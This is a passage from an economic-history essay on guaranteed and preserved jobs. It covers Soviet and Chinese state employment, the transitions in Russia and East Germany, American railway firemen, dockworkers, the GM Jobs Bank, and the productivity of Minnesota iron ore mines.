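A study of 50 enterprises in 1970 found that 62.5% of the 23,800 workers they released had moved to other posts at the same enterprise. Many filled vacancies, which benefited the country if those posts were useful. But one Soviet critic worried that moving and retraining people could cost more than it was worth if they worked just as inefficiently somewhere else.

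### Security and compulsion

Kornai severely criticized Soviet-type economies, but he counted permanent full employment among their real achievements. It gave people a steady income and made them less afraid of their employers. It also brought women into paid work. In 1959, according to figures quoted by Nintil, 72.6% of working-age women were employed in the official economy or studying full time. Socialist countries had higher employment than capitalist countries at the same level of development, and women accounted for much of the difference. The government wanted their labour more than it wanted equality, and women still did most of the housework.

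Job security lowered workers' wages, since each enterprise divided its wage fund among more people than it needed. Workers also had little reason to work hard, because anyone who faced discipline could threaten to leave and expect to find another job quickly. Prices rose by only 1% to 3% a year, but people often could not find what they wanted in the shops. Many turned to unofficial markets for repairs and other services, where some of the sellers were workers with time and energy left over from their official jobs.

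Job security came with an obligation to work. Until 1956, quitting without management's permission was a crime. Between 1957 and 1961, most of the Soviet republics adopted anti-parasite laws, which made it an offence to live without "socially useful" work. Nintil reports that the authorities could punish people who had gone without such work for more than four months. The harshest penalty, according to Granick, was banishment to areas of work camps. People without a job also got no benefits, and after three weeks they lost their record of uninterrupted service, which affected their social security.

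Unlike the people offered jobs in the Austrian pilot, Soviet citizens were not free to refuse, so high Soviet employment is limited evidence that people wanted to work. Someone who took a job may have wanted one, needed the money or feared the police. The evidence is somewhat better for married mothers, who were under less pressure to work. Most of them took jobs anyway, though often because the family needed a second wage.

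### What the planning system caused

In Kornai's account, the drive for rapid growth created an enormous demand for labour, which eventually used up the supply. The government turned full employment into a right only after that. Managers would have hoarded workers even without that right, because they faced unreliable supplies, a wage fund tied to headcount and no risk of bankruptcy.

The Shchekino experiment supports this view. Officials changed the wage fund rule but kept the duty to find displaced workers new posts, and enterprises still shed about an eighth of their staff. The wage fund rule must therefore have caused much of the overmanning by itself. The result depended on nearby vacancies, though, and it doesn't show that a whole economy could have done the same.

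Shortages in the shops also had causes other than job protection. Planners decided what factories made and kept prices fixed for years, so shops would often have stocked the wrong goods even if every factory had employed the right number of people. Granick argues that planners had to keep prices fixed to protect existing jobs. But they also used fixed prices to control the economy and hold down inflation, so job protection was at most one reason among several. The wage fund system also contributed heavily to the failure to attract enough workers to Siberia, because planners feared that ministries would spend any extra money for Siberian wages elsewhere.

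Weak discipline is harder to attribute to either job protection or the labour shortage alone. Job protection made it hard for Soviet managers to dismiss lazy workers, but dismissal would not have been much of a threat anyway while nearby factories were short of labour. An economy with the same job protection but few vacancies might have had more disciplined workers, because anyone who lost a job would have struggled to find another. The lack of vacancies would also have made it much harder for factories to find new jobs for workers they no longer needed.

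## What happened when China and the former Soviet bloc ended job guarantees

In the 1990s China, Russia and East Germany all stopped guaranteeing employment, though many Russian firms kept workers they did not need. China has the best data, and there is evidence that production there improved once surplus workers moved elsewhere, but that people who would struggle in an ordinary labour market ended up worse off. This suggests that the guarantees had been holding the economy back while protecting those people. The effects in Russia and East Germany are harder to interpret because their economies collapsed just as the guarantees ended.

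### The iron rice bowl

The Chinese called a lifetime state job an "iron rice bowl". Until 1978 the government assigned almost every urban school-leaver to a work unit, which also provided housing, medical care and child care. Workers could not look for jobs themselves or quit, and most earned little more than they needed to live on (Xu and Zuo 2023, *Liberalization to Inequality*). Many could pass their jobs on to their children. Even in 1989, after a decade of market reforms, only 0.5% of state workers quit, were fired or had their contracts lapse (Berkowitz, Ma and Nishioka 2015, *Recasting the Iron Rice Bowl*). Soviet workers changed jobs far more often.

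Chinese state firms employed many more workers than they needed. *Labour Market Aspects of State Enterprise Reform in China*, an OECD working paper, puts the surplus at 20% to 25% of the firms' industrial workforce, while many of the Chinese sources Solinger consulted for *Labour Market Reform and the Plight of the Laid-off Proletariat* put it at a third. By the 1990s local governments could no longer afford the firms' losses. In Zhucheng, 103 of 150 state firms were losing money at the end of 1992. Their combined losses equalled 18 months of the city government's revenue, according to China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour rights group.

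In 1995 China's central government decided to keep only the largest state firms and lease or sell the smaller ones. Layoffs accelerated after a Communist Party congress endorsed the policy in September 1997.

Nobody knows exactly how many people lost their jobs in China. Labour ministry figures show 21 million layoffs from state firms between 1994 and 2005. China Labour Bulletin counts 30 million from 1998 to 2004, including layoffs from collectives, which were mostly smaller firms under local control. *The SOE Reform, Massive Layoff and Private Economy Boom in China* (Xia, 2025) uses a figure of more than 28 million for state firms alone. *Reluctant Entrepreneurs* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites 35 million between 1995 and 2001, and *State Enterprise Reform in China* (Lovely and Liang) gives almost 50 million over a decade, or 40% of the public-enterprise workforce.

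The 35 million figure is almost exactly the fall in state employment over those years, from 109.5 million to 74.1 million. That fall presumably includes retirees and workers whose firms were privatized, so it probably overstates layoffs. The official counts could understate them, because they covered only workers who were *xiagang*, or "stepped down from the post". These workers had held a permanent job, still had a formal tie to the firm and had not found other work.

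### Why state firms became profitable

Berkowitz and colleagues used annual surveys that covered every state-owned industrial firm and the larger private ones. Between 1998 and 2007, employment in state-owned manufacturing fell by 62.5%, while profits rose from 2.8% to 21.6% of value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of materials. Berkowitz and colleagues found that surplus workers had been only part of the firms' problem.

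In their model, managers of state firms weigh profit against the political benefit of employing people. They estimated that spending 100 yuan on wages brought a political benefit worth about 55 yuan of profit in 1998 and 27 yuan in 2007. A manager in 1998 would therefore have kept a worker who brought in only 45 yuan for every 100 yuan of pay, but by 2007 the worker would have had to bring in 73 yuan.

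State firms' other source of profit was cheap capital. They could borrow on better terms than private firms, and they used the money to replace workers with machines. Their capital per worker rose by 151%, compared with 86% at private firms.

The state firms' productivity also grew, but over the period it was still 13.4% lower than that of foreign-owned firms in China. This measure counts capital and materials as well as labour, so a firm cannot raise it just by replacing workers with machines. Only the largest state firms, which had close ties to the central government, matched their private and foreign rivals. State firms that the government later privatized started out 4.8% more productive than those it kept, and the gap widened to 6.4%. Berkowitz and colleagues conclude that layoffs alone did not fix firms that the state still controlled. The economist Andrew Batson argues in *Layoffs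 and the limits of state-enterprise reform* that the economic boom probably did more for state firms than the reforms did.

*The impact of China's millennium labour restructuring program on firm performance* (Dong and Xu, 2008) found that downsizing at industrial firms around the turn of the century seriously hurt productivity in the short term. After severe cuts, productivity growth fell by similar amounts in state and private firms. After mild cuts, it fell more in private firms, perhaps because they had fewer surplus workers.

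That is surprising if the workers really were surplus. Firms may have lost useful people along with the surplus, or had trouble reorganizing the work. They may also have been in difficulty already. Dong and Xu found that firms were more likely to downsize when their prices fell or they had spare capacity, and either problem could have lowered measured productivity by itself. The results do not rule out a gain in later years, but they make it unsafe to assume immediate savings.

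### Where the workers went

The larger benefit may have come outside the state firms. Xia compared how places with heavier and lighter layoffs changed after the reform and found that the layoffs encouraged people to start businesses and moved state workers into private firms. Private manufacturers hired more people, produced more and became more productive.

Fang and colleagues used China's register of firms to look more closely at new businesses. Between 1995 and 2001, state employment fell by 27% in the average province. It fell by 5% in Tibet and by 43% in Heilongjiang, an industrial province in the north-east. They compared the provinces before and after 1998. For every 10 percentage points that state employment fell, the number of new firms rose by 7.5%, or about 2,050 a year.

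The new firms also did better when their founders came from provinces with more layoffs. For every 10 points more layoffs, gross profits were 3.3% higher and the chance of surviving five years was 0.44 percentage points higher. Fang and colleagues think state jobs had attracted many of the people best suited to run a business, because those people highly valued the security, status and benefits. Before the layoffs, state employees were on average better educated than entrepreneurs, which fits this explanation. If they are right, the iron rice bowl kept some capable people from starting firms, in addition to costing China the wages of idle workers.

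The register doesn't show who had worked for the state, so Fang and colleagues had to infer that laid-off workers founded the additional firms. Provinces that cut more state jobs might also have been friendlier to business in other ways, so the researchers predicted each province's layoffs from its mix of industries in 1995 and the national layoff rate in each industry. With this method, the effect on the number of new firms roughly doubled, to 14.5%, and the effect on gross profits rose from about 3% to about 50%. The effect on profits stayed positive, but its size is hard to trust because it changed so much.

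Few laid-off workers could have founded these firms. If state jobs had been spread evenly over China's 31 provinces, 10% of them would have been about 350,000 jobs per province. An extra 2,050 firms a year is about 14,000 over seven years, so even if a different laid-off worker had founded each firm, only about one in 25 laid-off workers would have founded one. The rest needed someone to hire them, or worked for themselves in businesses too small to be included in this count.

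### The people who were laid off

Solinger talked to about 60 laid-off workers in Wuhan in 1999 and 2000. One woman washed dishes for 12 hours a day and earned 300 yuan a month, about $36 at the time. Another did housework at 3.2 yuan an hour, sometimes only once a month. A third woman's job, her third since leaving her enterprise, was to stand at the gates of the idle plant where she had once worked.

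Some people were glad to leave. One, a 38-year-old trained in accounting, had left voluntarily and earned more as a manager at a schoolmate's computer company, while his old firm supposedly held his post for him. But Solinger found that most middle-aged workers had too little education for the better jobs in the growing private sector and had to compete with rural migrants for the other jobs. Many of the people Solinger met were working on the streets, so they were probably worse off than the average laid-off worker.

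Official help often fell short. Wuhan's re-employment centre for the textile trade was responsible for 10,000 people, of whom about 400 had found work by 1998, according to a local newspaper that Solinger quotes. Employers soon dismissed 44% of the workers the centre had placed, for reasons unrelated to their performance.

Xu and Zuo have broader evidence from household surveys between 1992 and 2004. They compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, by their share of jobs in state firms and collectives before the reform. In a prefecture with the average share, 32%, employment fell by 5.3 percentage points more than it would have with no state jobs, and incomes rose 37.2% less. Income losses were more than twice as large near the bottom of the distribution as in the upper part.

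Young people also did badly. Among people without a high school diploma, employment fell more than three times as much for under-25s as for over-40s. The old system had assigned people their first job as well as letting them keep it, but now young people had to persuade an employer to hire them.

Xu and Zuo calculate that the reform explains about 40% of the rise in income inequality over the period. In their presentation *SOE Reform and Inequality* (2023), they define this rise as the gap in income growth between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles in the same prefecture. The estimate assumes that places with many state jobs would have kept pace with the rest without the reform. Some of these places had old industries that might have declined anyway, in which case the reform would explain less.

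Fang and colleagues found that average wages rose faster in cities where the state had cut more jobs, which looks like the opposite result. Both findings can be correct, because average wages leave out people without jobs and rise automatically when low-paid workers lose theirs. Real wages at state manufacturers also more than tripled between 1998 and 2007, so workers who kept their jobs did well while many of their former colleagues did not.

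### Russia: keeping the job and losing the pay

Russian output fell by more than a third between 1990 and 1995, but employment fell by only 11%, from 75.3 million to 67.1 million. Many firms cut pay instead of jobs, or paid wages months late. Clarke (1997), in *Structural Adjustment without Mass Unemployment?*, writes that wages went into "free fall".

*Reviving Dead Souls* (Standing 1997) reports a 1996 survey of about 500 factories, which were using an average of 53% of their capacity. Of the managers surveyed, 45.3% said they could produce the same amount with fewer workers. Averaged across all the factories, managers thought they could cut 9.6% of their workforce, which seems low given that nearly half of capacity was idle.

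Firms had already sent many of the surplus workers home on "administrative leave", often for months and with little prospect of return. In December 1995, 19.3% of workers in engineering were on unpaid leave. By the following May, firms had mostly switched to partly paid leave, but the typical payment was the minimum wage, which covered about a tenth of what a person needed to subsist.

The rules encouraged firms to send workers home instead of dismissing them. A firm that dismissed a worker owed two or three months' wages, but one that sent the worker home could wait for a resignation and pay nothing. For a time, firms also paid a tax if their average wage exceeded a limit, so they could reduce their tax bill by keeping people on the books for almost no pay. Like the Soviet wage fund, these rules gave managers a reason to keep workers they had no work for.

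Fewer than 3.5% of Russian workers were registered as unemployed in 1996, but a labour force survey put the rate at 9.5%. Registering often required a long journey and hours in a queue, and the benefit averaged about 10% of what people needed to survive. Clarke estimated that at least 30% of the economically active population had no regular employment and lived on casual work, home-grown food, pensions and benefits.

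Clarke describes how economists drew very different lessons from this. The World Bank thought that worker-controlled firms were hoarding labour and obstructing reform. Richard Layard, a British economist, thought that workers' willingness to accept lower pay would help Russia recover. Standing thought the low unemployment was an illusion and wanted to bring the hidden unemployment into the open. Clarke agreed with Standing that the labour market was extremely flexible, but disagreed that the government should force people into open unemployment. Clarke thought labour had become so cheap that firms had no reason to invest in using it better.

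Labour turnover also stayed high, which suggests that workers were not reluctant to leave their jobs. Firms could have cut their workforces faster by not replacing those who left.

Russian workers in the 1990s bore the cost of keeping their jobs through lower wages. Unlike the American railways that kept their firemen, most Russian factories could not sell enough to pass the cost on to customers. Some workers may still have valued these jobs, because enterprises provided benefits and work might resume.

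Male life expectancy fell from about 65 in 1987 to 58 in 1995. Standing mainly blames economic insecurity and stress, and thinks the deaths held down the unemployment figures. Starting from 1987 makes the fall look worse, because Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had temporarily reduced deaths in the mid-1980s. Public healthcare also deteriorated. It is uncertain how many of the deaths were due to lost work, especially because many people who lost their work still officially had a job.

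### East Germany: losing the job and keeping an income

East German workers lost their jobs much faster. In July 1990 East Germany adopted the West German mark, and firms had to pay wages converted from East German marks at one to one. These firms were far less productive than western ones, and most could not sell enough to cover their costs. A government agency, the Treuhandanstalt, took over thousands of state firms and had sold or closed nearly all of them by the end of 1994. Total employment fell by about a third between 1989 and 1993.

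Several programmes eased the effects of the job losses. Early in 1991 about 2 million people were on publicly subsidized short-time work, and many of them had no work to do. Temporary job-creation schemes employed about 400,000 people in 1992, and more than 800,000 older workers took early retirement. Most of the money came from the west, which sent the east net transfers worth roughly 4% to 5% of western output each year for much of the decade.

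The transfers kept most households from the kind of poverty that spread in Russia. Pensions rose, and so did pay for people who still had jobs. Life expectancy dipped around 1990 and then climbed, helped by better medical care. But unemployment was still well above 15% a decade after unification, and many younger people had moved west.

Surplus labour explains only part of the job losses. The currency conversion made East German goods too expensive, and unions and employers then agreed to raise wages quickly towards western levels. With lower wages, some factories might have survived with fewer workers. Some economists proposed subsidizing wages, arguing that the government would otherwise pay benefits to many of the same people. The government never adopted a general subsidy.

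### What speed and compensation changed

| | China | Russia | East Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 32% of state jobs, 1995–2001 | 11% of all jobs, 1990–1995 | About a third of all jobs, 1989–1993 |
| Economy at the time | Growing fast | Output down by more than a third | Industry collapsed, then partly recovered |
| Who supported the workers | Employers and local governments, very unevenly | Mostly employers, who paid little or nothing | Mainly the west, through taxes and social insurance |

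Russia lost jobs more slowly than East Germany, but Russian workers suffered more. Slow job losses help if workers use the time to find other work, or if their firms keep paying them. Russian workers had few other jobs to move to, and many went unpaid.

China's layoffs were fast too, but they came after almost two decades of growth in private and foreign firms. Dong and Xu (2009), in *Labor restructuring in China*, found that job creation kept closer pace with job losses in China than it had in central and eastern Europe or the former Soviet states early in their transitions. Xu and Zuo draw a similar contrast between China, where the economy grew and inequality widened, and East Germany, where other researchers found a general recession. China's gains are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government ended job guarantees in a slump.

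Compensation mattered most for people's incomes, and it depended heavily on who had to pay. East German workers could draw on western money even if their employer had closed. Chinese workers were supposed to get severance pay, a monthly subsidy for up to three years and then up to two years of unemployment insurance. In a survey of 11 Chinese cities, most workers received a package worth about three years' salary, though pension and insurance contributions took much of it. But China Labour Bulletin reports that laid-off oil workers at China Petrochemical received about 100,000 yuan each on average, while those at a machine factory in Inner Mongolia got between 6,000 and 12,000. Some workers at poor or badly run firms got nothing, and the firms with the most people to lay off were often the least able to pay them.

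China's state firms and collectives provide the nearest thing to a test of compensation within one country, because collective workers received less severance pay and less help finding work. Xu and Zuo found that a prefecture with the average share of collective jobs, only 15%, lost almost as much employment as one with the average 32% share of state jobs, and that its income growth suffered more. This is partly because collectives cut a larger share of their jobs, 64% between 1996 and 2002 compared with 41% at state firms. Adjusting for that removes most of the difference in employment, but the income loss per job cut is still about twice as large for collectives. Less generous compensation may explain some of this, as may collective workers' lower level of education, which would have made it harder for them to find well-paid work even with the same support.

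## Preserved jobs on railways, docks and car assembly lines

Workers in market economies have also treated their jobs as a kind of property. Their claims came from union contracts and sometimes from law, and their employers had to earn enough from customers to keep honouring them. Employers could often save money by paying workers to give up these claims, and most of the big disputes over preserved jobs in American and British industry ended with such a payment. The fight over locomotive firemen is especially well documented because it lasted nearly fifty years and a series of government panels took evidence on it.

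### How firemen came to ride on diesels

In 1937, when American railroads owned few diesels, they agreed with the firemen's union to put a fireman on main-line passenger diesels and on most freight and yard diesels weighing more than 90,000 pounds. The major railroads then had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, according to figures they later gave to an emergency board, a temporary panel that the president appoints to investigate a railway dispute and recommend a settlement. Emergency Board No. 208's *Report to the President* (1985) also records their complaint that six of the nine companies on the negotiating committee had owned no diesels.

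The promise became expensive as diesels replaced steam, and more valuable to the firemen as other railway jobs disappeared. Gamser, Wallen and colleagues, in *Procedures Under the Railway Labor Act*, a panel discussion among labour arbitrators, put total railway employment at 1,420,000 in 1945 and 720,000 in 1962. In 1956 the railroads asked to drop the rule, then withdrew the request in return for three years without wage demands, so the union in effect gave up raises to keep the jobs.

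The railroads tried again in 1959, with a publicity campaign against "featherbedding", which they said cost them $500 million a year. This figure covered much more than firemen. Time's *Railroads*, a 1962 news report, describes an engineer who could earn $39.95 for four hours' work because the pay formula depended partly on distance. In another article, Time reported a federal finding that train crews in 1958 worked 57% of the hours they were paid for, down from 64% in 1947. A formula based on distance pays more per hour as trains get faster, so part of the gap between hours paid and hours worked was not due to surplus workers.

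### What the firemen did

In 1960 the railroads and the unions agreed to let a presidential commission study their dispute. The commission had five members from each side and five neutral members, and took 13 months. In February 1962 the neutral members concluded that thousands of firemen were "not essential to the safety or efficiency of railroad operations". They wanted the railroads to stop hiring firemen for freight trains and yards, keep those with ten years' service, and pay the others to leave. A man with five years' service would get 60% of his old pay for three years, and could keep whatever he earned elsewhere. The railroads reluctantly accepted the report, but the commission's union members complained that it treated "living men as pieces of rolling stock".

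A job can be useful without being essential, and Emergency Board No. 154's *Report to the President* (1963) shows how narrowly the railroads and unions disagreed about firemen. The railroads wanted to keep firemen on passenger trains. They also accepted that somebody on a freight train had to watch the left side of the track, pass signals to the engineer and deal with engine faults, but they thought the brakeman, who usually rode in the cab too, could do this. The unions hinted that the railroads could do without firemen on a good number of daytime yard and branch-line jobs.

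Arbitration Board No. 282, which Congress created later that year, found no evidence for the charge that firemen did no useful work, which it said people had made "frequently and irresponsibly". But it agreed that most freight and yard diesels did not need firemen. On a typical freight train, the fireman was a third lookout in the cab. This had some value, but every neutral panel judged it to be worth much less than his wage.

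The union made its fullest safety case in 1970, after thousands of firemen's jobs had gone. Emergency Board No. 177's *Report to the President* (1970) describes charts linking rising accident rates to the loss of firemen, and medical testimony about the stress on engineers who worked without a fireman. The railroads answered that the accident figures had little or nothing to do with firemen. The board did not find the union's evidence compelling and thought most of it repeated what earlier panels had heard.

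Accident rates from before and after the cuts could not have settled the question, because traffic, track and equipment were also changing. The panels' agreement is still good evidence against the union, though they weren't fully independent, since each relied on the work of earlier panels. The union had a stronger argument that engineers were promoted from among the firemen and the railroads were now short of engineers. Both emergency boards recommended training programmes to address the shortage.

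### The 1963 award and what it saved

By the summer of 1963 a national rail strike was close. In August Congress banned it and, for the first time, ordered binding arbitration. The award let the railroads eliminate 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service and let the union choose which 10% to keep.

In upholding the award in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, B. & Q*, Holtzoff (1964) noted that both sides had wanted to avoid mass dismissals and let the jobs disappear gradually. But the railroads also wanted "a reasonable limit to their generosity", which the arbitrators set by length of service.

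| Fireman's service | What he got |
|---|---|
| Less than two years | Severance pay and dismissal |
| Two to ten years | His job, unless the railroad offered a comparable one with five years' guaranteed employment; severance pay if he refused the offer |
| Ten years or more | His job until he died, retired, resigned or gave cause for dismissal |

Men who had worked only occasionally got less. Over the next two years the railroads cut about 18,000 firemen's jobs, roughly 60% of those the award covered. The railroads paid about $36 million in separation allowances, and about 1,200 men moved to other railway jobs, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Bangor and Aroostock R. Co. v. Brotherhood of Loc. F. & E* (1966).

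The payments averaged only $2,000 per eliminated job, although the men who received them got more than that, because the railroads also eliminated jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. In 1970, when the union wanted many of the jobs back, the railroads told Emergency Board No. 177 that restoring all 18,000 would have raised the cost of firemen in 1969 from $179 million to $412 million, or about $13,000 per restored job. Even allowing for wage increases since 1964, the railroads had paid only a few months' wages for each job they eliminated. They said they had saved more than $1 billion in six years.

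The railroads were already paying $179 million of the $412 million. The extra $233 million would have taken a little over a third of their net operating income for 1969, which is a lot for a struggling industry. The railroads also pointed out that the full $412 million was about two-thirds of that income, but this comparison makes the dispute look bigger than it was because it includes what they were already paying.

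The emergency boards' reports do not trace where the men went, so they cannot establish whether the country gained too. Conditions were favourable for finding other work, since American unemployment fell from above 5% in 1963 to 3.5% in 1969. A better measure of lost output would compare production before and after a change in work rules, as one study of iron ore mines did.

### Twenty-two more years

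The award expired in 1966. The District Court ruled that the 18,000 jobs were permanently eliminated but that the railroads could not dismiss anyone else under the award's terms. Firemen with more than ten years' service kept their jobs for life. A man hired at 20 in 1953 could therefore have stayed until he turned 65 in 1998.

Emergency Board No. 177 recommended that the railroads hire no new firemen, let the job disappear by attrition, and make retirement compulsory at 65. About 4,000 working engineers were 65 or older, and each retirement would open an engineer's job for a fireman. In 1972 the railroads and the union agreed on a training scheme that made the fireman's job largely an apprenticeship for becoming an engineer.

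About 5,000 firemen's jobs were left in 1985, the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. That summer the firemen's committees voted 46 to 43 against a national agreement that would have sent the issue back to arbitration. Emergency Board No. 208 then said that the firemen's duties had disappeared by 1960 and that the job should now be eliminated through attrition. It called the job's survival for 22 years after the 1963 award "a tribute to their bargaining efforts". The two sides settled on similar terms that autumn.

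### The second person in the cab

Freight crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, usually an engineer and a conductor. The dispute since then has been over whether trains need the conductor. In 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration, the American safety regulator, proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. It dropped the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person trains were less safe. A court threw out that decision in 2021, and the agency adopted a two-person rule in 2024.

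In August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. The court applied a lenient test, considering whether the agency had the authority to issue the rule and had explained itself reasonably. It did not decide whether a second person prevents accidents. A large railroad can still run a train with one person if it convinces the agency that this is at least as safe, and small railroads can often do so just by giving notice, especially if they carry nothing hazardous.

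In 1963 Emergency Board No. 154 wanted the union to prove that removing a fireman would be dangerous, whereas the 2024 rule requires large railroads to prove that removing a conductor would be safe. Both claims are hard to prove because serious accidents are rare and have many causes, so the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. A safety rule can therefore preserve a job for decades without anyone establishing how much it improves safety.

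### The docks

Before containers, gangs of dockworkers moved most cargo piece by piece. On the American West Coast, their union had won rules that spread the work among more people. One rule limited how much a crane could lift at once. Another required dockworkers to unload goods from pallets delivered by truck and then stack them on a pallet again. In some gangs, half the men rested while the other half worked.

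The union gave up most of these rules in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960. In return, the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years and promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen. A man with 25 years' service could retire with $7,920 on top of his pension. If machines reduced the available work, the employers would top up the men's pay to the equivalent of 35 hours a week.

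The top-up proved unnecessary. Trade grew, partly because of the Vietnam War, and in 1966 the registered men divided the unused money among themselves. The employers saved far more than $29 million. Many longshoremen came to think their union had sold the rules too cheaply, and their resentment helped cause a strike of more than four months in 1971 and 1972.

New York's employers made a similar trade in 1964, but it cost them much more. In exchange for smaller gangs, they guaranteed longshoremen pay for 1,600 hours a year, later raised to 2,080, a full-time year. Container ships then moved to new terminals in New Jersey, and the old piers in Manhattan and Brooklyn emptied. Men without work reported to a hiring hall in the morning, showed a badge and went home with a day's pay. This was closer to a cash transfer with an attendance requirement than to a job. Employers funded the guarantee through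 charges on cargo, which gave shippers a reason to use other ports.

Britain protected dockers by law. Before 1947, dockers were hired by the day, and men crowded at the gates each morning hoping for a few hours' work. The National Dock Labour Scheme of 1947 replaced this system with a register of dockers who were entitled to minimum pay. Unions held half the seats on the boards that ran the scheme, so an employer could not dismiss a registered docker without union consent. From 1972, if a dock company closed, the remaining companies had to take on its registered men.

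The number of registered dockers nevertheless fell from nearly 80,000 to under 10,000 by 1989, largely through retirement and voluntary severance. The government then abolished the scheme and offered up to £35,000 to men who lost their jobs. A national strike collapsed within weeks, and most of the dockers left the industry over the next three years.

Felixstowe was a minor port in 1947 and stayed outside the scheme. It became Britain's largest container port, while many docks within the scheme declined. Its freedom to hire and organize work probably helped, but so did its location near continental Europe as British trade shifted there. London's old docks would have lost most of their traffic anyway, because large container ships could not use them.

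Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have kept their claims to jobs rather than selling them. They went on strike for three days in October 2024 and then won a contract that runs until September 2030, raises base pay by about 62% and bars fully automated terminals. Employers can introduce some semi-automated equipment if they first agree staffing with the union, and press reports say they must add workers when they add cranes. Like the railway agreement of 1937, the contract preserves jobs before the machines arrive. If automation becomes much cheaper, the union could sell these protections for a high price in 2030.

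### The General Motors Jobs Bank

General Motors and the United Auto Workers created the Jobs Bank in 1984. A worker with at least a year's service who lost a job to new technology, outsourcing or higher productivity went into the bank and kept full pay and benefits. At first it did not cover layoffs caused by falling sales, but later contracts extended it to many of those. Some workers did voluntary work or took classes, while others sat in a room and did crosswords. Workers in the bank generally had to accept an opening at a nearby plant, but not one across the country.

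The union intended the jobs bank mainly as a deterrent. If GM had to pay displaced workers anyway, it would have less reason to displace them and more reason to find them something to do. This worked reasonably well while the company could sell enough cars, but by the mid-2000s it could not. In 2005 and 2006 GM had between 5,000 and 8,000 people in the bank. Each cost $100,000 or more a year in pay and benefits, which brought GM's annual bill to between half a billion and a billion dollars.

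The jobs bank's direct cost was less than a tenth of the more than $10 billion that GM lost in 2005, although the bank became a symbol of the company's decline. The guarantee may have done more damage by making labour a fixed cost. Suppose a car sells for $18,000 and needs $15,000 of parts and $4,000 of labour. If GM pays the workers only when it builds the car, it loses $1,000 by building it. If it has to pay them either way, building the car leaves it $3,000 better off than not building it. GM therefore had a reason to keep making cars that it could sell only at a discount.

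In 2006 GM offered its factory workers buyouts. Someone with ten years' service could take $140,000 in exchange for giving up retiree health insurance and all other benefits except an earned pension. About 34,000 people left through the buyouts and early retirement, and by the end of 2008 only about 1,000 were still in the jobs bank. The government's rescue loans that winter included a target of ending the jobs bank, and GM and the union closed it in February 2009.

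### When a job is worth buying

A worker ten years from retirement might hold a preserved job that costs the employer $60,000 a year, when the worker could earn $40,000 elsewhere. Ignoring interest, the employer would save $600,000 if the worker left, and the worker would lose $200,000. Any buyout between those amounts would leave both better off. The $400,000 difference is what the worker would earn in the other job.

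If the worker could not find another job and placed no value on free time, leaving would cost them the full $600,000, so a deal would gain nothing. This is why buyouts go more smoothly when jobs are plentiful and appeal to people who are close to retirement and want the time. It also suggests that a buyout is a rough test of whether a preserved job is worth keeping. A worker who turns down a generous offer may have few alternatives, or may value the job for reasons besides pay.

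Workers can also lose their claim to a job before they sell it. British dockers had a legal right to their jobs until Parliament repealed it, and the workers still in the Jobs Bank in 2009 depended on a company that was about to go bankrupt. The West Coast longshoremen may have accepted too little money in 1960, but they made their deal while they could still keep the machines out.

Only some of these settlements were voluntary. The West Coast union agreed to its terms, and GM's workers chose whether to take the money. American firemen with less than two years' service and the British dockers whose scheme the government abolished received compensation but had no choice.

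### People with no job to sell

Attrition protects everyone who already has a job by closing the trade to people who don't. The emergency boards' proposals for new training and combined jobs gave later applicants another way into railway work, but the firemen's settlement gave them no money. Nobody had promised them anything, and they had no vote in the union. This probably did them little harm in the 1960s, because other jobs were easy to find. It would matter much more if many industries stopped hiring at the same time.

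Some workers in these industries were also left out. Many firemen in the American South had been Black, but the firemen's union did not admit Black members. In 1941 it agreed with railroads there to limit Black firemen to half the jobs in each district and let white men displace them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1944 that the union had to represent all firemen fairly, but many Black firemen had already lost their positions. On the West Coast, the 1960 agreement excluded partly registered longshoremen, known as B-men, who got work only after fully registered men had taken the jobs they wanted.

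New hires at GM bore part of the cost of preserving jobs. The 2007 contract let the company hire many workers at about half the usual wage while existing workers kept their pay, so two people could do similar work on the same line for very different wages.

A large new settlement of this kind is under way on the railways. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern want to merge, and in August 2026 the federal regulator set a schedule for reviewing the plan (Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, 2026). Workers normally get up to six years of income protection after a railway merger, and only if they can show that the merger harmed them. Union Pacific (2026) promises instead to make any job cuts from the merger through attrition, and has put this promise in writing with several unions.

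Union Pacific (2025) announced that the largest of these unions, SMART-TD, which succeeded the firemen's union, had agreed to support the merger before the regulator. The deal therefore gave the railroad political support as well as flexibility. The Teamsters, who represent engineers and track workers, oppose the merger. *Teamsters Oppose Proposed Union Pacific-Norfolk Southern Merger* (Coulton, 2025) quotes their complaint that the companies "refused to make real commitments to protect the jobs".

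In *Jobs for Life*, Perkes (2026), Union Pacific's head of human resources, says the job guarantee covers every union employee working at the time of the merger, whatever happens to rail traffic or the economy. The guarantee does not cover anyone hired after the merger.

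## What keeping surplus jobs cost: statistical studies of industries

In the 1980s, iron ore mines in Minnesota and Canada abandoned many of their work rules within a few years, while their ore and equipment stayed much the same. This makes them an unusually good test of how much such rules had reduced production. *What Determines Productivity* (Schmitz 2005) found that the mines doubled their output per hour of work, mostly by changing how people worked.

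### Iron ore and the threat from Brazil

For nearly a century, mines near the Great Lakes were almost the only suppliers of ore to the region's steelmakers. Ore is heavy and cheap, often selling for as little as $10 a ton at the mine, so shipping costs largely decide who can compete. In 1994 it cost $6.50 to ship a ton from Brazil to Europe and $24.35 to ship it to Chicago. Minnesota's mines could therefore charge far more than the European price before Brazilian exporters would gain by selling in Chicago. Mining towns took part of the extra income in taxes, and the United Steelworkers union won good pay and detailed work rules.

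Steel production then collapsed on both sides of the Atlantic, and Brazilian mines needed new customers. By 1984 importers were offering Brazilian ore in Chicago and Cleveland for $12 to $15 a ton less than Minnesota ore cost. Minnesota's output had already halved between 1980 and 1982. All eight of its pellet mines shut for a time while their owners considered closing them for good, and two stayed shut for years.

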